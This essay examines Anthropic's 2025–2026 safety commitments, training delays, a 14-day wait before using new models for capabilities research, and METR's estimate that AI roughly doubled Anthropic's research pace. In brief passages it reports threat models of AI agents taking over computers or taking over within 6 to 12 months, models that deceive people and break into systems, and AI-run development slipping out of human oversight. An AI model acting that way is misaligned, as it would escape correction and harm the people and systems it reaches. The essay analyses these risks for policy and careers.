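In May 2025, Anthropic also made its security standard easier to meet just before the standard was due to apply. The change removed the requirement that the company be able to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Shortly afterward, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections.

The most important change came in February 2026. According to PC Gamer, Anthropic replaced its promise to stop training models that crossed danger thresholds with promises to put safeguards in place, publish safety evaluations and explain how it was handling the risks. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, this could lead to "a world that is less safe". It kept a narrower commitment to delay development if its leaders thought both that Anthropic was clearly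 ahead and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Suppose Anthropic finds that its next model could help terrorists make a biological weapon, and the necessary safeguards will take three more months. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic had to stop training stronger models until the safeguards were ready. Under the 2026 policy, it can continue if OpenAI is only a few weeks behind, because Anthropic has no clear lead. The commitment to delay is therefore weakest in a close race, which is when developers are most tempted to cut corners, according to the race models.

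The new commitment is also harder to check. An employee could often tell whether Anthropic's safeguards were ready, but she would need to know a good deal about OpenAI's unreleased models to tell whether Anthropic was clearly ahead.

Anthropic's defenders can reply that a company should not keep a rule it would break in a crisis. If Anthropic's leaders had already decided that they would not stop while others continued, the old promise was misleading, and dropping it was more honest. That is a good argument for changing the text in 2026, but it does not help the people whose belief in the earlier version led them to join in 2023 or 2024.

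In November 2026 Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. A rule like the original one would have required the company to stop if it crossed such a threshold without the matching safeguards, but by 2026 it had much more freedom to decide how to respond.

### Limits on the strongest models in 2026

Anthropic restricted some of its strongest models in 2026. It delayed the release of Mythos, and later that year paused the general release of new frontier models until it had improved its *misuse classifiers*, programs that detect and block dangerous requests. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying this pushed back some launches.

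These decisions cost money, but a company might have made them for ordinary commercial reasons. A car maker that finds a fault in a new car's brakes will usually delay the release, because accidents lead to lawsuits and frighten buyers. Anthropic would face the same problems if a criminal used Claude to shut down a hospital. Its willingness to delay a release is only modest evidence that it would make a sacrifice for the rest of the world.

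Anthropic also delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model, limiting its use while staff continued testing and strengthened their monitoring. This bears more directly on the race, since researchers who cannot use a model freely will get less help from it in building the next one. How much the delay slowed Anthropic depends on how long the limits lasted and which teams they affected, and Amodei gave neither detail in the passage CyberScoop quotes.

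Restrictions that a government imposes reveal little about what Anthropic would give up on its own. When President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, Anthropic lost sales, but the only part it had chosen was its earlier refusal to allow certain military uses. An official order to withdraw a model would likewise mainly show what the government wanted. Mowshowitz also points out that other considerations sometimes compel Anthropic to act, so a step that looks voluntary may not be. A lab might, for example, announce a voluntary delay because it expects officials to demand one the following week.

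### What Anthropic does alone, and what it wants others to do too

Anthropic has been open about using AI to speed up its own work. Its *When AI builds itself* says the company was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase.

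Anthropic published those figures along with a call for the world to be able to slow or pause AI development. It suggested arms-control agreements on nuclear missiles as a loose model, and wanted a credible way for labs to show they had slowed down. But Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic supported a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs" near the frontier, in several countries, agreed to stop under the same conditions. The company conceded that pausing alone would be easier, but thought it would mostly give the lead to whoever kept going.

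Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about algorithms, as saying, "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down." The conditions would suit a company that wanted to continue, because it could support a pause in public without expecting one to happen. A sincere company would also ask for them if it expected its rivals to ignore its example. Anthropic's actions before any agreement exists are better evidence of its intentions than the conditions are.

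In September Amodei said the whole industry should slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of AI agents could take over large numbers of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But embedded evaluators were still the only part of his plan that did not depend on other companies or governments.

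The prospectus that Anthropic filed in October followed the same division. Nolan reports that it warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from the company's technology. Mowshowitz reads it as saying that Anthropic would accept evaluators but would not otherwise slow frontier development on its own. He thinks the core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not do this.

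In September Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement must be "pursued very carefully, if at all", and in October the company told investors in its prospectus that its business depended on something very close to it. A company can consistently want limits on everyone's AI development and still move fast until they exist. Prospectuses also emphasize risks, partly to protect the company from lawsuits. Still, this one gives a fairly clear idea of what Anthropic expects to do if no law or agreement imposes such limits.

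Then, on 30 November, Amodei announced steps that went further than investors had been led to expect. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy it. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay, and that he would extend it if progress was unsatisfactory by January.

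Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Staff can still use the new model for safety and security work during that time (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

| | What Anthropic does alone | What Amodei wants for every frontier lab |
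| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside evaluators | Has admitted them since October 2026 | A legal requirement |
| Wait before a new model helps build the next | 14 days, as an experiment | Perhaps 60 to 90 days, by law |
| Training | One delay of at least six weeks | Legal power to block training until safeguards catch up |

Amodei still opposes a complete halt. Anthropic had sounded more open to one in June, when it wanted the world to have the option.

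### How long is six weeks?

Amodei called the training delay "very substantial" because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The critic CA23 expects Anthropic to end up with less than a month of lead to use for alignment. If that is right, a six-week delay could erase its whole lead.

In September, Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The six-week delay was only a little over a tenth of a year. At the rate of progress Epoch estimated, 14 points a year on its index, six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points.

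The delay also slows Anthropic more than it slows the frontier. Suppose Anthropic's next model would have set a new record on 1 June, and OpenAI was going to match it on 9 June. Anthropic's model now arrives on 13 July, but OpenAI still reaches that level on 9 June, so the frontier advances eight days later than it would have. If OpenAI was going to reach that level first, the delay doesn't directly slow the frontier at all. It might do so indirectly if OpenAI's managers feel less pressure and take longer over their own testing.

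Anthropic could make up some of the six weeks too. Its researchers can spend the time improving the training data, and the chips reserved for the new model can do other work. Outsiders also can't easily confirm that the company would otherwise have started in November, because training runs often slip for reasons unrelated to safety, such as late data centres and bugs in the code. The evaluators inside Anthropic may be able to find out.

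Investors did not seem worried. Nolan reports that the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Perhaps they thought better security was worth a six-week delay, or that the delay was too short to matter. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, especially since rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to break encryption.

### What a 14-day wait costs

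The mathematician Olle Häggström was scathing about the 14-day wait. He had compared the AI race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's September plan to slowing down to 50. Häggström, who thinks the driver needs to stop, changed the 50 to 85 after reading the November essay (Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

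Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the most dangerous AI. Six 14-day waits add up to 84 days. The true delay would be shorter, because Anthropic's researchers can keep working with the previous model during each wait.

If each new model makes research 30% faster than the last, work that takes researchers 14 days with the old model would take about 10.8 days (14 ÷ 1.3) with the new one. Each 14-day wait would then set Anthropic back only about three days, and six waits would set it back about 19. If each new model doubled the speed of research, Anthropic would lose seven days per wait, or 42 days over six waits.

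| Wait after each model | Delay per generation if research gets 30% faster | Delay over six generations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | 3.2 days | 19 days |
| 60 days | 13.8 days | 2.7 months |
| 90 days | 20.8 days | 4.1 months |

On these numbers, even the legal version would not give researchers the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for, though he also wants regulators to be able to block training. The 14 days are easier to justify as a short experiment than by the time they save. They can show whether a wait is practical, which would help lawmakers who want to require a longer one.

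Eli Lifland belongs to Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction that doesn't go far enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China were determined to race, he would resume development, but as slowly as possible without losing to it.

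Lifland and Amodei disagree partly about how hard alignment is. If a year or two of hard work could nearly solve it, six weeks is a small but useful contribution, and a domestic speed limit might provide most of the remaining time. If it needs ten years, Anthropic could give up its entire lead and still gain almost none of the time required.

### Has any of this slowed Claude down?

Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. The record supports this, since Anthropic gave up a consumer market in 2022, sales to companies based in China, a military contract and several early launches. But a lab can lose a lot of money in these ways without slowing the improvement of its models, as long as it can still afford enough chips. Anthropic has not been short of money, and its models reached the frontier in 2024 and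 set a record in 2026.

Nearly all the steps Anthropic has taken that could slow its capabilities date from autumn 2026. The most underrated may be a transfer of staff. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they included several of its most senior capabilities leads.

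Suppose 150 people move in total, and Anthropic has 2,500 researchers and advanced engineers, as in the earlier example about reputation. Then 6% of them have left other work. That is a real loss, but Anthropic's research and engineering staff have been growing by about 152% a year, and at that rate it could hire another 150 in a little over three weeks. New recruits would not easily replace the senior leaders, so the transfer could slow Anthropic for longer than the headcount suggests. Some of the alignment work will also make Claude a better product.

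Anthropic has therefore shown that it will give up sales for safety, and it has recently begun to give up some speed. The training delay, the staff transfer and the limits on internal use have probably set back its own capabilities by weeks and the frontier by less. Nothing comparable appears in the record from 2022 to 2025, when early supporters expected the company to stay behind the frontier.

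January will be a better test than November, when Anthropic delayed training just after releasing a model that set a record. If its security still isn't good enough in January and OpenAI or Google has moved ahead, a second delay would hurt its competitive position much more.

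## How short timelines change the cost of speeding up

Anthropic's six-week training delay in 2026 may do more good than the roughly three months the world may have gained when the company kept Claude off the market in 2022. A *timeline* is an estimate of when AI will reach some transformative level of capability, and many people who study AI have recently shortened theirs. If they are right, the 2026 delay falls in the last year or two before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers have much better models to study and much less time left.

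### Which month is lost?

Suppose dangerous AI will arrive in December 2028. If OpenAI had released GPT-3 a month sooner, and every later model had followed at the same intervals, dangerous AI would arrive in November 2028 instead. The time between GPT-3 and dangerous AI would stay the same. The lost month would come from before GPT-3, when safety researchers had no model like it to study.

Now suppose the labs keep to the original schedule until 2028 and then cut a month from that year. Dangerous AI again arrives in November, but researchers lose a month when they would have had models that can deceive people, break into computers and do research. Losing that month is probably much worse than losing an earlier one.

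Time lost late is also harder to make up. If an alignment researcher finds in 2021 that her test misses half of a model's dangerous behaviour, she has years to build a better one. If she finds this out in October 2028, a launch in November instead of December may leave her too little time to fix the test.

### Would slowing down in 2023 have helped?

Amodei seems to think the early months had little value for safety. He writes that slowing AI "made little sense" in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, but that it makes sense now.

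This argument suits his company. In 2023, Anthropic was trying to catch up with OpenAI, so a slowdown might have left it behind. Now a slowdown might help it stay among the leaders. The argument could still be right, but his company's interest in it is a reason to check it carefully.

The argument works well for research that needs capable models, but building institutions and developing basic theory also needed the earlier years. When work takes a fixed number of years, an early month is worth as much as a late one. Suppose a government starts setting up an AI inspectorate in January 2024 and needs five years to pass a law, hire inspectors and teach them to test models. The inspectorate opens in January 2029, a month after dangerous AI arrives. If AI development had slowed by two months at any time in those five years, the inspectorate would have opened first.

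The same is true of slow theoretical work. A mathematician who needs eight years to work out how an AI's goals might change as it learns can't do it all in the last year, however good the models are by then.

Amodei accepts part of this when he writes that society must have a say in how people use AI and that more time for public debate is "surely a good thing". People could have used more time for that debate in 2023 too.

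His best answer is that institutions use extra time only if somebody has already started the work. Before ChatGPT, few legislators were thinking about AI, so an extra month in 2021 would probably have produced no extra law. By the middle of 2023, Congress was holding hearings. So although early months were worth less than late ones for technical safety work, the early months after ChatGPT may have been nearly as valuable as late ones for putting laws and inspectors in place.

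### Capability overhang

Paul Christiano had a different reason to worry less about early acceleration. He thought slower progress later would partly cancel it. A lab that speeds up early uses chips, data and ideas that would otherwise have built up unused (the "capability overhang"), which leaves less for a later jump.

Let *o* be the share of an early speed-up that slower progress later cancels. A push of *m* months then brings dangerous AI forward by

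*m* × (1 − *o*) months.

If *o* is three-quarters, a lab that puts the whole field a month ahead in 2020 brings dangerous AI forward by only about a week.

Remmelt Ellen objects that early success also pays for more chips, so *o* could be small or even negative. Suppose a popular chatbot puts the field a month ahead and also attracts investment that later saves another two weeks. Then *o* is −1/2, and dangerous AI arrives six weeks sooner. ChatGPT may have had this kind of effect, given how much Google and Microsoft spent after it appeared. Nobody knows the value of *o*, and it probably differs from one advance to another.

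Even if Christiano was right about the early years, his argument does little to justify speeding up now, because the slowdown that offsets a speedup takes time. A lab that put the field a month ahead in 2020 left years for progress to slow down again. If a lab does the same just before AI becomes dangerous, there is little time for that slowdown, so dangerous AI arrives about a month sooner.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano now wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better, and that he expects very rapid progress soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Wanting a pause now is consistent with his earlier view, since someone can think that acceleration did little harm in 2020 and a great deal in 2026.

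Overhang is also an argument against pausing now. Suppose labs stop training for six months but keep installing chips, and the world's supply of AI chips doubles every year. When the labs start again, they have about 41% more computing power than when they stopped, so their next models could improve unusually fast. Researchers would have had six months to study the current models, but a large enough jump could erase much of what they had gained. A pause that also limited the chips available for training would lead to a smaller jump.

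### The sum for one hire with less time left

The earlier sum for one hire valued a year's delay at 2 percentage points of risk, which meant that about six and a half hours of acceleration cancelled the benefit of making the careful lab slightly likelier to be first. If a year is now worth 5 points, which is still less than Ryan Greenblatt's estimates implied, the break-even is

0.0015 ÷ 5 = 0.0003 years, or about two and a half hours.

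The alignment researcher's case gets weaker too. In the earlier example, she made the whole field 0.1% faster for two years, which added 0.004 points of risk. At the new value, the same speedup adds 0.01 points. If every lab uses her method, she still removes 0.0265 points, more than two and a half times the harm. But if she has only a one-in-ten chance of producing the method, her expected benefit is 0.004 points. That equaled the harm under the old value, but the harm is now two and a half times as large.

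Short timelines also limit how much any one person can speed things up, because she has less time to do it. The table shows this for someone who makes the field 0.1% faster until dangerous AI arrives.

| Time until dangerous AI | Value of a year's delay | How much sooner it arrives | Risk she adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 years | 2 points | 3.7 days | 0.02 points |
| 2 years | 2 points | 17.5 hours | 0.004 points |
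| 2 years | 5 points | 17.5 hours | 0.01 points |
| 1 year | 5 points | 8.8 hours | 0.005 points |

Someone who joins with ten years left adds twice as much risk as someone who joins with two, even though each hour of acceleration adds less. If later progress cancels three-quarters of the early acceleration, the ten-year figure falls to 0.005 points. Short timelines therefore increase the risk from each hour of acceleration, but not necessarily the total risk from each recruit.

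Short timelines can also eliminate the benefit of her research. If the method takes three years to develop and dangerous AI is one year away, no lab will ever use it, but her other work may still help Anthropic build its next model. If she thinks that timeline has a 50% chance of being right, she should halve the good she expects from the method. A less ambitious method that labs could use within six months might then be the better project.

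### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence on how fast a frontier lab is now improving its models. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

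METR compared how fast Anthropic's models improved before and after October 2025, mainly using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It had scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try those models.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
| --- | --- |
| Main analysis of test scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
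| With models from every developer | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement | About twice, but 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR |

At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic makes almost two years of progress in one year. Researchers then have about half as long to study models at each level of capability. A model that would have led the field for six months might lead it for three.

The estimate could be too high or too low. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before October 2025, which would exaggerate the increase. The figure for all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The scores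 mostly reflect tasks with clear answers, so they don't show whether AI has improved as quickly at choosing what to research.

Most of METR's team thought that the pace had roughly doubled. One member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, which is the kind of conflict that Karpf, the critic of embedded evaluators, had predicted. METR disclosed the offer and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

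Outsiders can't properly check the conclusion because Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic told METR it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster.

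Someone who fears acceleration should want Anthropic to keep some of its methods secret. If the company published how it achieved a large improvement, OpenAI and Google might have the same method working within months. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's profits and makes the company harder to criticise. Congress could read the full report in private, and Mowshowitz (2026) suggests in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Congress subpoena the company.

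Redactions also can't stop people from carrying knowledge between labs. A researcher who leaves Anthropic for a rival may know which of last year's ideas failed, which could save her new colleagues months of experiments without her breaking any rule.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors probably contributed a lot in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

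Anthropic's staff disagreed about what caused the acceleration. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI's help they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. But hiring explains an acceleration only if the rate of hiring also rose, and Anthropic had been growing quickly for years.

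In informal polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had pointed out that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys.

A small trial gives stronger but narrower evidence. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. METR assigned the models at random, so the difference probably came from the models rather than the people. But this was a pilot with a single task whose result was easy to measure.

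Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why a twelvefold gain for each researcher can be consistent with only a doubling of overall progress. She works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

1. AI improves through larger training runs and better methods. If half of the usual progress comes from better methods and training runs keep growing at the old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. If two-thirds comes from methods, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows a range of 2 to 3.
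2. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to √(work × computing). With computing power unchanged, tripling progress takes nine times the work, and doubling it takes four times.
3. Researchers find the easiest improvements first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more work. Cotra's rough guess for the current gain is 10 times.

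Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved this, however many people it hired. Her result depends on several simple assumptions, so it may be close to the staff's figure of 12 only by coincidence.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that she and METR give AI too much of the credit. When AI makes researchers more productive, a sensible company also gives them more chips for experiments. He uses a model in which progress is proportional to

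work^0.55 × experiment computing^0.45.

If both inputs grow by the same factor, the extra work accounts for 55% of the gain. Applying that share to METR's 80% reduces the part due to AI to 44%. METR ruled out faster growth in training runs, but a company can use more chips for experiments without growing its training runs any faster.

Tadepalli's figure is probably too low if AI has made researchers ten times as productive, because Anthropic would struggle to find ten times as many chips for experiments in a year. But his argument is still useful for policy, because if chips for experiments contribute much of the acceleration, regulators could slow it by restricting them. Tadepalli favours such restrictions, which would also reduce the overhang after a pause as long as labs couldn't stockpile the chips.

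A doubling in the pace of AI progress doesn't mean the pace will keep doubling. In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) accepts that the assessment points to shorter timelines but considers it only moderate evidence for an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI improves itself faster and faster until it reaches superintelligence. So far, a shortage of chips hasn't stopped additional research labour from speeding up progress, but it could later. Even without an explosion, he expects fully automated research to make progress two to three times as fast, and he thinks the world can't handle that.

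### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company meets it if it observes or expects improvement in its models at twice the baseline pace, and AI could plausibly be responsible for a substantial part of the increase.

In August 2026, Anthropic's public risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one set of figures in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. The review agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was low at that time.

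On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this claim on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The company did not say which future models it meant or when it expected them.

Using forecasts is sensible because test scores arrive late. Suppose a lab's research doubles in speed in January, but the first model to benefit is not ready for testing until July. A company that waits for the scores will spend six months at the faster pace before deciding how to respond. Anthropic admitted to investors that it had once noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened. People who plan to be careful only once the final, most valuable months begin may therefore not recognize those months until they have passed.

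### What does a human hire add when AI does the research?

Whether AI makes one more researcher matter less depends on whether it multiplies people's work or replaces it. Suppose Anthropic has 2,500 researchers and AI makes each of them ten times as productive. One more researcher gets the same help, so she adds 0.04% to the total, as she would without AI. But if AI systems work independently and do as much as 22,500 people, the total is equivalent to the work of 25,000 people, and she adds only 0.004%.

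Anthropic seems closer to the first case for now. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though staff saw early signs that this might change soon.

Exceptional people can still speed up AI progress considerably. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* found that Mythos Preview improved in two months by more than the earlier trend would have produced in eight. It also reports that Anthropic said it was confident that the gains it could identify came from human research and not from AI's help. Anthropic hasn't published enough detail for outsiders to check this explanation. If it is correct, a few people's ideas moved the frontier by months in 2026, when AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code.

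A discovery of a given size brings dangerous AI forward by less time when everyone is moving faster. When Epoch's index was rising 14 points a year, an idea worth one point saved the field about 26 days; at twice that rate, it saves 13. An ordinary engineer probably matters less for speed than in 2023, especially if her main skill is writing code quickly, but someone who can tell which of ten easy experiments should get scarce chips may matter as much as before.

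Human judgement may matter more for setting the direction of research. If AI makes the alignment researcher ten times as productive, she might finish her three-year project in one year, even if some of the experiments can't go any faster. But she will need chips to run both the AI and the experiments, and her managers decide how many she gets. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check before METR reached a conclusion. Before she accepts the job, the researcher could ask how the lab divides its computing power, or at least ask for a written promise about her own team's share.

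Companies will also need people to check what AI has done. Anthropic warned investors that as it uses Claude to speed up its work, it may lose sight of some processes, which may become hard for any group of people to understand and control. It plans to record critical AI development work and use AI to look for threats and suspicious behaviour by staff and models. Someone still has to decide whether a warning justifies stopping a training run, and a safety hire who does that well could be very valuable even if she never invents a new method.

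Automation could also weaken her influence. Anthropic's leaders listen to worried staff partly because losing them would hurt the company. Today, a hundred resignations by people like the employee with the written list could do serious damage. If AI could do most of those people's work, the leaders could ignore such resignations more easily.

The time new hires need to become useful also matters if Christiano is right that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. A researcher who needs three months to learn Anthropic's systems and earn her colleagues' trust would have only three to nine months left to make a difference. Engineers already at the company could start much sooner, so Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 of them to safety work might achieve more in that time than hiring the same number of new people.
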